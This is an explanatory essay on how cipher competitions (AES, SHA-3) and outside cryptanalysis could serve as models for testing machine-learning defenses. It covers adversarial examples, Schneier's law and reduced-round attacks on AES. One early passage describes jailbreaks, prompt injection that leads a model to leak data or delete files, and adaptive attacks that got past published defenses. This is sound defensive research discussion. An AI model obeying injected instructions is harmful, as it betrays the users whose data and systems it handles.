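# Cipher Competitions and Independent Cryptanalysis as Models for Testing Machine Learning Defenses

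## Why is a designer's own testing not enough?

A cipher is an algorithm that scrambles data under a secret key so that only holders of the key can read it. A machine learning defense is a method for keeping a model (a program that has learned its behavior from data) working correctly when someone chooses its inputs or training data to make it go wrong. Both have to withstand deliberate attacks, and the first person to test either one is usually its designer. The designer can show that every attack they thought of fails, but an attacker needs only one that the designer did not think of.

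Cryptographers deal with this problem by having rivals attack new designs. The cipher AES and the hash function SHA-3 came out of public competitions in which experts spent years attacking each other's entries, and engineers trust them largely because those attacks failed. Most published defenses for machine learning have not been tested this way, and when outsiders did attack such defenses, they often succeeded quickly. Whether the same practice could work for machine learning depends partly on why self-testing falls short, because outside testers correct some of its faults much better than others.

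### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A cipher uses a key, which is a string of bits, to turn readable plaintext into scrambled ciphertext. Anyone who holds the key can reverse the process. Someone without it can still try every possible key, which cryptographers call brute force. They measure the work this takes in powers of two. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, a 128-bit key has 2^128, and each extra bit doubles the work. A hash function reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can feasibly forge one, for instance by making a second document with the same fingerprint as the first. "Scheme" is the general word for any cryptographic algorithm, including signature systems and methods for exchanging keys.

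Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks on a scheme. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, counts a cipher as broken once someone finds a weakness that an attacker could exploit with less work than brute force, even if the attack is impractical. For example, an attack that takes 2^120 operations breaks a cipher with a 128-bit key, although no computer could finish the job. More generally, a break is any attack that takes less work than the designers claimed an attack would need. This strict standard lets outsiders report a weakness in a design long before an attacker could use it.

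### Models, defenses and adaptive attacks

Much of the research on defenses concerns image classifiers, models that attach a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. A changed version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance and ε is small. Under one common choice of D, the attacker may not change any pixel by more than ε. Such limits, together with assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, make up the threat model, and designers claim only that a defense holds within it.

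One standard way to measure robustness is then the expected worst-case loss:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over all x′ such that D(x, x′) < ε

Here f is the model, y is the true label, and L is a score for how wrong the model's answer is. The outer average is easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples. Testers can rarely compute the inner maximum, so they run an attack and record the worst input it finds. A weak attack finds a less harmful input, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. Any robustness figure that comes from attacks therefore partly measures the attacker's strength.

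Random testing will not make up for what a designer's own tests miss. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an adversary searches for one deliberately.

Language models brought two further kinds of attack, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to produce something its developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may then leak private data, delete files or send messages the user never asked for. For both kinds of attack, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed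 against the defended system.

That rate means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers tried. Many designers reuse a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models, whereas an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the particular defense to target its weak points. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Designers can also run adaptive attacks on their own work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google doing so for its Gemini models, on the grounds that a resourceful attacker who knows the defense will optimize against it. The case for outside testers therefore has to show that something is still missing even when designers make a serious effort to attack their own work.

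### Schneier's law

In a memo to amateur cipher designers, Schneier (1998) stated a maxim of cryptography: anyone, from the hopeless amateur to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. He thought the only way to prove that a designer had done this was to have the best cryptographers spend years analyzing the algorithm.

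The writer Cory Doctorow named this Schneier's law in 2004, though the idea is much older, as Schneier acknowledged in *Schneier's Law*. Charles Babbage remarked in 1864 on the "strong conviction" of everyone slightly acquainted with deciphering that he could construct a cipher nobody else could read. The historian David Kahn made a similar remark in *The Codebreakers*. Babbage and Kahn were describing a vain belief, while Schneier objects to people using their failure to break their own cipher as proof of its strength.

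The strength of a designer's failure to break their own cipher as evidence depends on how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a beginner would spot the flaw in a bad cipher one time in twenty. Then 95 of every 100 bad ciphers pass the beginner's test, so passing is almost no evidence that a cipher is strong. A master who would spot the flaw nine times in ten lets only 10 through. Schneier grants in the memo that a cipher deserves a look if one of the world's best cryptographers has failed to break it. He also grants that amateurs sometimes design strong ciphers. Their own tests cannot distinguish those ciphers from the rest. On this reading, the law leaves self-testing with some value, depending on the tester's skill at breaking ciphers.

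Repairing a design after each failure does not help much. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, compares the habit to an engineer whose first bridge stands for a day, the second for three days and the third for two weeks. The fourth has lasted a month so far, but it would be unwise to drive a truck over it. He also tells of a cryptographer who grew tired of an amateur's endless patches and showed him three sealed envelopes, each containing an attack on the latest version. The cryptographer let him read one and told him to come back once he had found the other two attacks, but the amateur never returned.

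People should therefore learn to break schemes before they design them. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, recalled a 1991 conversation with Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency. Snow said he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes. Zimmermann replied that practically nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, himself included, and Snow said this made his agency's job much easier. As a student, Zimmermann had invented what he thought was a brilliant scheme, and years later he found it in textbooks as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking.

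Schneier's own example is Twofish, a cipher that he and his colleagues entered in the AES competition. He wrote that anyone could have designed something like it, and that its strength lay in the analysis. The team spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it, breaking simplified versions and studying variants. They would have had no confidence in that work if they had not already broken other people's ciphers.

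The advice reached machine learning twenty years later, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put Schneier's sentence on a slide in their 2018 conference talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and drew the same corollary for defenses. They also said that an evaluation should be a failed attempt to show that the defense is wrong, which reverses its usual purpose.

### Why Kerckhoffs's principle lets outsiders in

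Outsiders can test a design only if they know what it is. The argument that a cipher's method can be published safely dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. Three are practical: the system must work over the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use. The other three have remained more relevant. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. The correspondents must also be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

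When Kerckhoffs wrote about secrecy, he meant keeping the tables, codebooks and machines secret, and he said explicitly that he did not mean the key. He reasoned that an army must give this equipment to every officer who uses the cipher, and the enemy may capture a set in any skirmish. The army can then easily replace the key, but not the whole system. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and everything else, including the algorithm, must be treated as public knowledge.

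A designer can follow the principle without publishing, by assuming that the enemy knows the algorithm but still keeping it secret. But if the assumption holds, publication tells the enemy nothing new, and it lets people whom the designer does not employ test the cipher. Those testers know the whole algorithm and lack only the key, just like the assumed enemy, so their failures are direct evidence about that enemy's chances. And because users' secrets are keys they pick themselves, a single analysis of the cipher applies to everyone who uses it. When the algorithm is secret, only insiders can look for flaws. Schneier thought that unpublished ciphers were mostly very weak, and the same issue of his newsletter describes a commercial program for controlling a computer remotely, with an encryption option that an eavesdropper could defeat by trying 256 values.

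Kerckhoffs came close to this argument. He was astonished that French scholars and professors recommended wartime ciphers that any moderately experienced codebreaker could break in under an hour. He attributed this partly to the lack of serious published work on codebreaking, which left the people choosing ciphers with no idea how ciphers fail. He told of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry while the official who handled such messages was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries were free to copy, and he wanted officers to learn codebreaking too. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, therefore read him as an early advocate of publishing attacks.

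In machine learning, the principle requires a designer to assume that the attacker has read the paper. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random quantity added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the output they see.

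### Imagination, effort and interest

Designers misjudge their own work for several reasons that Schneier's law runs together, and outsiders help with them to different degrees.

One problem is that designers test a defense with the same attacks they designed it to stop, so the flaws that survive are mostly ones that never occurred to them. Spending more time on testing does little to fix this. Athalye and colleagues credited the designers whose defenses they examined with serious effort and estimated that evaluation filled about half of most of the papers, but they still broke most of the defenses they attacked. According to Carlini and colleagues, that team had spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them, which suggests that knowing where to look mattered more than the hours spent attacking.

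Outside testers can find what a designer overlooked only to the extent that they think differently from the designer. Suppose each tester has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a bad design, and so a 70% chance of missing it. If ten testers search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 to the power 10, or about 3%. If the ten learned from the same textbook and try the same attacks, that chance stays near 70%, even if they work for different employers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI systems that write, defend and test software, plausibly predicts from its model of the problem that a defender that has learned from the same kind of data as the code it protects will tend to miss the same cases. The paper adds that different blind spots don't help if the tester is unreliable. It cites an experiment in which, in roughly one case out of six, renaming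 things in a program was enough to change the verdict of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on whether the code was vulnerable.

Limited effort is a simpler problem, because a designer with money and patience can do more testing, as the Twofish team did. The designer can also avoid the most common shortcut, which is to run a well-known attack with its default settings and stop when it fails. Outsiders can add more hours, but publishing a design does not guarantee that they will examine it. Schneier warned amateur designers that good cryptographers were busy and picked targets that were interesting or likely to yield a publication, and that a cipher posted to an internet newsgroup by an unknown would not get a second glance.

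Designers also want their defenses to succeed, and this can bias even an honest test. An attack can fail because the defense is sound or because the tester ran it incorrectly, and the result looks the same either way. Some defenses, for example, distort the gradients, the signals an attack program uses to decide how to change an image. The program then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. A designer who hopes for a low success rate has little reason to look for such an error, but would check the code carefully if the rate were surprisingly high. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to change their frame of mind completely when testing and try as hard as they can to show that the defense does not work, which is difficult for someone who has just spent a year building it.

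Of the weaknesses in a designer's own testing, bias is the one that outsiders correct best, because a rival gains by finding the error. But rivals have biases too. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, while readers expect a defense to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. To prevent the worst of this, Carlini and colleagues propose that an attack should count as breaking a defense only if it stays within the designer's stated threat model. The attacker's bias is also easier to check than the designer's. An attacker who claims to have fooled a classifier can supply the image for anyone to test, but a designer who claims that no such image exists has no comparable evidence to offer.

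Outside attackers can miss errors in how a defense is measured. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports an experiment on a guardrail, a defense that screens what passes through a language model. The experiment changed only the text in one internal slot, which the defense could read, and kept the same attack, prompts, defense and judge that scored the answers. Depending on that text, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four test settings or in none. The fault lay in the measurement, so a stronger attack would not have exposed it. A field that relies on outside attackers also needs people who will check how designers measure their results.

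### Does a proof exempt the designer?

Schneier's law holds because designers can test only the attacks they think of. A mathematical proof seems to offer a way around this limit, because it can cover every attack at once. Cryptographers typically define security against every possible attacker whose computing power stays within a stated limit, including attackers who use methods nobody has thought of yet.

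The most famous such proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction to Cryptanalysis*, Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can achieve perfect secrecy, in which the ciphertext reveals nothing about the plaintext, only if the key is at least as long as the message. The one-time pad meets that condition, but it is rarely practical, because two people who can safely exchange a key as long as all their future messages have already solved most of their problem. Kerckhoffs had conceded in 1883 that his conditions ruled out a mathematically indecipherable system. One of those conditions was a key short enough to memorize, so Shannon's proof shows that he was right for any message longer than the key.

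With short keys, a security proof has to rest on an assumption, commonly that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any feasible computer. The proof then shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve the problem. Nobody has proved that the problems in use are hard. People trust that they are because attempts to solve them have failed, which is the same kind of evidence that supports an unproven cipher. A proof still helps the designer, because many schemes can share one assumption, which gives many people a reason to attack it. But it only moves the need for outside testing from the scheme to the assumption.

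A security proof also applies to a mathematical design, which the product being sold may not follow. In 1998 a company named TriStrata was winning favorable press for what it called a one-time pad system. Schneier's consulting firm read the public documentation and concluded that the product did not use a one-time pad, so none of the proofs applied to it. He thought the company was more likely ignorant than deceitful. More subtly, a device can leak information that a proof about inputs and outputs does not consider. Schneier and three co-authors wrote a paper attacking the ciphers IDEA, DES and RC5 through such side channels, which include how long a computation takes and how much power it draws.

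Provable defenses exist in machine learning too, and Carlini and colleagues prefer them where they are available. They note, however, that as of 2019 the guarantees covered only small changes to an input, and the best unproven defenses appeared to be more robust by orders of magnitude. A typical proof establishes that, for a specific set of examples, no adversarial example exists within distance ε. It gives no assurance about inputs outside that set, which are the ones a deployed model will meet. They therefore deny that such a defense is provably correct in the way a cryptographic algorithm can be. They also make the guarantee conditional on the proof being correct, which someone other than the prover should check.

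The distance measure is also an assumption. A guarantee that covers changes of at most ε per pixel does not cover a picture of a dog rotated by a few degrees, although a person would see the same dog. For jailbreaks it is hard to define a distance, since the user can type anything. To prove a language model safe from them, a designer would first have to specify which inputs the proof covers and which answers count as harmful, and an attacker would start by looking for whatever the specification left out.

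## How did the AES and SHA-3 competitions work?

Publishing a cipher lets outsiders attack it but gives them no reason to do so. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, needed a new cipher and wanted experts to try to break the candidates before it chose one. It held a competition that anyone could enter with a published design, and the entrants were some of the most active attackers. Ten years later NIST ran a similar competition for a hash function.

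### The rules for AES

NIST wanted to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that dated from 1977. Its 56-bit key was becoming short enough for brute force to succeed, as Dworkin noted in *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (1999). On January 2, 1997, NIST announced that it would develop an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Before asking for designs, it asked the public how to judge them. According to NIST, the announcement drew numerous comments, and participants discussed the criteria further at a public workshop in April.

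NIST issued the formal call on September 12, 1997. Every entry had to be a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size blocks. It had to handle 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The designers had to disclose the whole algorithm and make it available worldwide without royalties. They also had to identify any patents their cipher might infringe and obtain written agreements that AES users could use the patents for free (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*).

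The call also listed NIST's selection criteria. Security came first, and it included resistance to cryptanalysis and the soundness of the underlying mathematics. What NIST called "cost" covered licensing, speed and memory use. The remaining criteria concerned the design, including its simplicity and whether it would run well both as software and as a dedicated circuit.

### Fifteen ciphers under attack

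NIST received 21 AES submissions and accepted 15. Bernstein (2014), in *Cryptographic competitions*, credits the accepted ciphers to 50 cryptographers. NIST presented them at a conference on August 20, 1998. IEEE's *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference* reports that the designers explained their ciphers there and answered initial questions, and that the meeting opened the first period of public analysis. Anyone could send comments until April 15, 1999, and NIST posted them all on its website. A second conference, held in Rome in March 1999, had 180 registered participants from at least 23 countries.

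NIST left most of the cryptanalysis to these volunteers. Its own staff timed the ciphers and ran statistical tests to see whether their output looked random. All 15 passed, although cryptanalysts had by then reported serious weaknesses in five. The tests later confirmed a flaw in one cipher, HPC, but only after someone had worked out what to look for.

Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, list what the attackers had found. Their results assume some knowledge of how block ciphers work. A block cipher repeats a scrambling step, called a cipher round, and mixes a different subkey into the data each time. The key schedule derives these subkeys from the user's key. Many attacks start from plaintexts and their ciphertexts. The plaintexts are called "known" if the attacker can use whatever is available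 and "chosen" if the attacker has to pick them. A reduced-round attack works only on a version of the cipher with some of its rounds removed.

| Candidate | Attackers, with their own entry in brackets | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| DEAL | Lucks; Kelsey (Twofish) | 192-bit keys give no more security than 128-bit keys; a tiny fraction of the longer keys have equivalents |
| FROG | Wagner, Ferguson, Schneier (Twofish) | For about one key in 2^30, an attack costs about 2^56 |
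| HPC | D'Halluin; Wagner (Twofish) | One 128-bit key in 256 has 2^30 equivalent keys |
| LOKI97 | Knudsen (Serpent), Rijmen (Rijndael) | An attack needs about 2^56 known or chosen plaintexts |
| MAGENTA | Biham (Serpent), Ferguson (Twofish), Biryukov and others | An attack needs about 2^64 chosen plaintexts |
| CRYPTON | Borst; Vaudenay (DFC); Wagner (Twofish); a team including Rijmen (Rijndael) | 2^32 of the 256-bit keys are weak; an attack works on 6 of 12 rounds |
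| DFC | Knudsen (Serpent), Rijmen (Rijndael) | An attack on 6 of 8 rounds needs about 2^70 chosen ciphertexts |
| E2 | Matsui, Tokita | Attacks work on 9 and 10 of 12 rounds |
| SAFER+ | Kelsey, Schneier, Wagner (Twofish) | With 256-bit keys, attacks cost 2^200 and 2^240 |

Members of rival teams helped attack all of these nine ciphers except E2. At least one member of Schneier's Twofish team helped attack each of six: DEAL, FROG, HPC, MAGENTA, CRYPTON and SAFER+. NIST treated the findings against DEAL, FROG, HPC, LOKI97 and MAGENTA as major. It considered the other findings too minor to disqualify a cipher by themselves. The attacks on SAFER+, for example, required far too much computation to be practical, and one also required the attacker to obtain encryptions under a second key related to the first.

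Even the major findings were of different kinds. HPC had equivalent keys, meaning different keys that encrypt everything identically, and Wagner said they made the cipher unsuitable for building a hash function. The FROG attack affected only a small fraction of keys. Dworkin's account of Wagner's talk gives different figures for the attack, 2^36 chosen ciphertexts and an even smaller fraction of keys, and Wagner admitted an error in his team's paper. FROG's submitter, Dianelos Georgoudis, asked him whether the cipher could be repaired. Wagner thought there was probably a quick fix for that group of weak keys, but he would not be confident that no other groups existed.

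### How MAGENTA lost

Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, had only six rounds with a 128-bit key, and its subkeys formed a sequence that was the same backwards as forwards. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, and several other people wrote up an attack on this symmetry during the conference where MAGENTA's designers introduced the cipher.

The attack required 2^64 chosen plaintexts and about 2^64 steps of analysis, compared with an average of 2^127 steps for brute force. It counted as a break because it saved a factor of 2^63, but it was far from practical. At 16 bytes per block, the plaintexts alone would fill nearly 300 million terabytes. Biham's group also had a version that counted as a break and needed only 2^33 known plaintexts, about 137 gigabytes, but took 2^97 steps.

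Biham presented the attack in Rome on March 23, 1999, and Klaus Huber replied for Deutsche Telekom the same day. According to Dworkin, Huber called the criticisms of MAGENTA exaggerated and sometimes incorrect. He said his team could easily remove the weakness in the key schedule, and he pointed to the cipher's small memory needs, fast key setup and clear design. When someone in the audience asked about the repair, he said he was still choosing among several new key schedules.

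Four teams proposed changes by the May 15 deadline, but Deutsche Telekom did not. NIST confirmed Biham's attack. MAGENTA was also very slow. The Twofish team measured C programs on a Pentium Pro and found that MAGENTA took 15 times as long as Rijndael to encrypt a block. NIST dropped MAGENTA in August 1999, a year after its first public presentation.

A new key schedule might not have saved the cipher. The call allowed small modifications but no substantial redesigns, since a redesign would make the existing analysis useless and leave little time to repeat it. NIST also counted a security repair against a cipher, reasoning that one exposed weakness might indicate others. It rejected a revised CRYPTON because the revision changed both the key schedule and the substitution tables. It accepted a change to MARS's key schedule that was meant to save memory and left most of the earlier analysis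 valid. The limit on changes prevented the endless patching that Schneier had complained about in amateur designs.

### From fifteen to five

Only some of the losing ciphers lost because they were broken. NIST first dropped the five with major weaknesses, but Nechvatal and colleagues note that these were also among the slowest. NIST might therefore have dropped some of them even if nobody had attacked them.

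NIST chose among the rest largely by comparing similar ciphers and keeping the better ones. Nobody had reported an attack on the full version of CAST-256, and it had a comfortable security margin, meaning many more rounds than anyone could break. But Serpent offered comparable security in less memory, and NIST doubted that it would ever choose two ciphers of that type. NIST also preferred Serpent to SAFER+, which was slow and had a smaller margin. CRYPTON and E2 resembled Rijndael and Twofish but were slower on most machines and had smaller margins. DFC was fast on 64-bit processors but much slower on others, and cryptographers disagreed about how much its security proofs established.

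These comparisons were harder because some candidates had been studied more than others. NIST had received no security analysis of some, while others already had published breaks. It warned that leaving a cipher off the shortlist was not necessarily a judgment on its quality, and that including one was not an endorsement. The five finalists were MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Rijndael from the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Serpent from Ross Anderson, Biham and Lars Knudsen, and Twofish.

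### Why NIST chose Rijndael

The second phase worked the same way, with fewer ciphers to attack. Cryptographers met in New York in April 2000, and NIST took comments until May 15. Nobody reported an attack on the full version of any finalist. *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (Jackson, 2000) reported on October 4 that NIST had picked Rijndael.

NIST had considered scoring each cipher numerically but decided against it, because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria and any scores would have been open to dispute. It also decided to name a single winner with no backup. Most participants at the New York conference had supported a single algorithm in a show of hands, and vendors feared that they would otherwise have to build every approved cipher into their products. Some commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to the finalists for extra safety, but people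 disagreed about which ciphers to change and by how much. NIST left the ciphers unchanged, partly because new versions would need new performance measurements and, in some cases, new security analysis.

NIST chose Rijndael even though Nechvatal and colleagues judged its security margin, like RC6's, to be only adequate and those of MARS, Serpent and Twofish to be high. With 128-bit keys, reduced-round attacks had reached 6 or 7 of Rijndael's 10 rounds, whereas the best attack on Serpent at any key size had reached 9 of 32. NIST was reluctant to read too much into these figures because a round of one cipher may scramble data more than a round of another. Some critics also worried that Rijndael's tidy mathematical structure might one day help an attacker, though none had found a way to exploit it.

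NIST's team agreed that Rijndael would give good security for the foreseeable future and thought its great advantage was that it ran well on almost any processor. It was fast on both cheap 8-bit chips and 64-bit processors, took little time to set up a key and needed little memory. NIST valued this versatility highly because it expected AES to last at least 30 years and could not predict which kinds of processor would dominate. Rijndael also used only simple operations that are among the easiest to protect against attackers who measure a device's running time or power consumption.

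Each of the other four finalists had a weakness that Rijndael did not. Serpent was generally the slowest in software, although it did very well as a dedicated circuit and its simple operations were as easy as Rijndael's to protect from timing and power measurements. Twofish had mixed results in software and average results in circuits, and critics said its complexity made it hard to analyze in the time available. RC6 was generally the fastest on 32-bit processors but did less well on 64-bit ones, and its decryption needed too much working memory for the smallest devices. MARS was complicated and required the most circuit area. Both RC6 and MARS used multiplication and data-dependent rotations, which are among the hardest operations to protect from such measurements.

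Rijndael had drawbacks too. Encryption and decryption use different functions, and in one study a circuit for both took about 60% more space than a circuit for encryption alone. Longer keys also slow it down, because they require more rounds. NIST accepted these drawbacks, published a draft standard for comment in February 2001 and issued the final AES standard on November 26, 2001.

### SHA-3

Attacks on the hash functions already in use prompted the SHA-3 competition. A hash function fails seriously if someone can find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same fingerprint. For a fingerprint of n bits, an attacker who hashes random inputs can expect to find a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues produced collisions for MD5, a widely used hash function. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack on SHA-1, then a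 federal standard, that would take about 2^69 operations instead of the expected 2^80. NIST had a newer family, SHA-2, but cryptographers feared that the attacks might extend to it because its design was related to SHA-1.

NIST opened the SHA-3 competition in November 2007, asking for hash functions with outputs of 224, 256, 384 and 512 bits. By Bernstein's count, it drew 64 submissions from 200 cryptographers, four times as many people as had designed the accepted AES candidates. NIST accepted 51 submissions in December 2008, cut the list to 14 in July 2009 and chose five finalists in December 2010: BLAKE, Grøstl, JH, Keccak and Skein. Several of the finalists' designers had also taken part in the AES competition, including Daemen, who worked on Keccak, Knudsen, who worked on Grøstl, and Schneier and Ferguson, who worked on Skein.

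NIST again allowed limited changes between phases. Before the second phase, Keccak's designers made it repeat its scrambling step 24 times instead of 18. NIST named Keccak the winner in October 2012, citing its large security margin, its elegant design and its speed in dedicated circuits. By then the attacks on SHA-1 had not led to a break of SHA-2, so NIST no longer needed an urgent replacement. It wanted an alternative, and Keccak worked so differently that an attack on SHA-2 would probably not affect it.

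The public argument over SHA-3 came after the competition ended, when NIST proposed in 2013 to reduce Keccak's capacity to make hashing faster. The capacity is the part of Keccak's 1,600-bit internal state that never receives message data directly and never appears in the output. A capacity of c bits gives security of about 2^(c/2) against attacks that ignore the details of the scrambling step. For a 256-bit fingerprint, NIST's proposal would have cut the capacity from 512 bits to 256. Finding a collision would still have taken about 2^128 operations, but finding an input that matches a given fingerprint would also have taken about 2^128, instead of the 2^256 that the call had required.

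Keccak's designers defended the proposal, arguing that 2^128 operations are far out of reach and that the scrambling step cryptanalysts had studied would stay the same. Critics replied that the competitors had designed their entries to a stricter requirement, and that users would not trust a standard whose security NIST had lowered after choosing the winner. This concern grew in September 2013, when newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency had weakened a NIST standard for generating random numbers. In November NIST went back to the original capacities for the four fixed-length versions of SHA-3, and it published the standard in August 2015.

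| Competition phase | Dates | Length | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES: call and submissions | Sept. 1997 – Aug. 1998 | 11 months | 21 received, 15 accepted |
| AES: first phase | Aug. 1998 – Aug. 1999 | 12 months | 15 to 5 |
| AES: second phase | Aug. 1999 – Oct. 2000 | 14 months | 5 to 1 |
| AES: drafting the standard | Oct. 2000 – Nov. 2001 | 13 months | 1 |
| SHA-3: call and submissions | Nov. 2007 – Dec. 2008 | 13 months | 64 received, 51 accepted |
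| SHA-3: first phase | Dec. 2008 – July 2009 | 7 months | 51 to 14 |
| SHA-3: second phase | July 2009 – Dec. 2010 | 17 months | 14 to 5 |
| SHA-3: final phase | Dec. 2010 – Oct. 2012 | 22 months | 5 to 1 |
| SHA-3: drafting the standard | Oct. 2012 – Aug. 2015 | 34 months | 1 |

### Why rivals did the attacking

The competitions gave busy cryptographers a reason to examine other people's ciphers. NIST had announced that one of the entries would become a federal standard, so any of them might one day protect a lot of data. The people best able to break the entries had submitted their own, and each rival they eliminated improved their own chances of winning.

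Breaking an entry also counted as research. NIST held the Rome conference in the same week and at the same venue as Fast Software Encryption, an academic workshop whose proceedings that year include attacks on CRYPTON, DFC and E2. A cryptanalyst with no cipher in the competition, such as Mitsuru Matsui, could therefore gain from attacking one. The royalty-free rule prevented designers from collecting license fees for the winning cipher, so for many of them the main reward was presumably the reputation that came with winning.

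Everyone worked from the same published specifications, so teams could build on each other's attacks and compare results. The ban on redesigns kept those specifications nearly fixed during each phase. Each cut then concentrated the effort on fewer candidates. NIST received 56 sets of comments when there were 15 AES candidates and 136 when there were five, so the average rose from fewer than four per cipher to about 27. Many comments concerned speed or patents, so the number of people looking for breaks may not have risen as steeply.

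Rivalry made other kinds of evidence less reliable. In Rome, Biham proposed comparing the ciphers' speeds after reducing each to the minimum number of rounds thought secure, plus two. Serpent, which had twice as many rounds as its designers believed necessary, came second by this measure. One of RC6's designers repeated the exercise with different timings and got a ranking closer to the usual one. Serge Vaudenay of the DFC team argued that the Pentium Pro was outdated and that a 64-bit processor, on which DFC was fastest, would make a better test. The chair of the opening session had advised the audience to consider each speaker's possible agenda. NIST could compare these claims with its own timings and check a reported break by working through the attack.

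Competitors also had no duty to publish what they knew. When someone questioned Biham's figures for CAST-256, he said he knew of attacks on versions with more than 20 of its 48 rounds. Asked whether he would publish them, he said he might, now that he knew they were the best results. The next day CAST-256's submitter, Carlisle Adams, told the conference that the best attacks he knew of reached 16 and 20 rounds.

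Still, the teams cooperated where they had a common interest. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) describes AES as the result of a cooperative effort by government, industry and academia. NIST worried that losing teams might claim the winner infringed their patents, so it asked every team to waive such claims. Eight of the 15 agreed without conditions, including the teams behind Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

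## How do failed attacks become evidence that a cipher is secure?

Cryptanalysts deliberately attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds, as they did with the AES finalists. If they attacked only the full cipher, they would usually fail without learning how close they had come. So they remove rounds until some attack works, and then try to extend it by another round. When they publish, they state how many rounds the attack covers and how much time, memory and data it needs. They usually measure time in encryptions, and data in plaintexts whose ciphertexts the attacker has to obtain.

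AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Few ciphers have drawn as many attackers, so it is a good example of how evidence from partial attacks accumulates.

### What an attack on a few rounds exploits

AES arranges each block as a four-by-four grid of bytes. Nechvatal and colleagues describe four steps in each round. The cipher replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, shifts the rows of the grid sideways, mixes the four bytes of each column, and combines every byte with a byte of that round's subkey using XOR. XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The last round leaves out the column mixing.

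In 1997 Daemen, Knudsen and Rijmen published an attack on an earlier cipher named Square, and it works on Rijndael too. The attacker requests encryptions of 256 plaintexts that are identical in 15 bytes, while the remaining byte takes each possible value once. The S-box maps different inputs to different outputs, so after the first substitution that byte still takes every value once. Column mixing then spreads the variation to four bytes, each of which also takes every value once. After the second round, the same holds for all 16 bytes.

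In the third round, column mixing combines bytes that all vary, so a single byte may now repeat some values and skip others. But the XOR of all 256 possible byte values is zero, and column mixing preserves totals of zero, so the 256 versions of any given byte still XOR to zero after three rounds, whatever the key. With random data, that would happen only one time in 256.

This lets the attacker break a four-round version. They guess one byte of the last subkey, use it to undo the last round for one byte position in all 256 ciphertexts, and check whether the results XOR to zero. The right guess always passes, while a wrong guess passes about one time in 256 and can usually be ruled out with a second batch of plaintexts. The attacker can do this separately for each of the 16 bytes, which takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. They can then work back from the last subkey to the original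 key.

Extra rounds force the attacker to guess more key bytes at once. With five rounds, the attacker has to undo two to reach the pattern. Column mixing makes one byte there depend on four bytes of ciphertext, so the attacker must guess five key bytes together, which gives 2^40 combinations. A sixth round, added at the start, brings in four more key bytes and raises the total to 2^72. Undoing a seventh round in the same way would require guessing all 16 bytes of the last subkey, which takes as much work as brute force. The designers' own attack reached six rounds, and they gave AES-128 ten.

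### Twenty-six years at seven rounds

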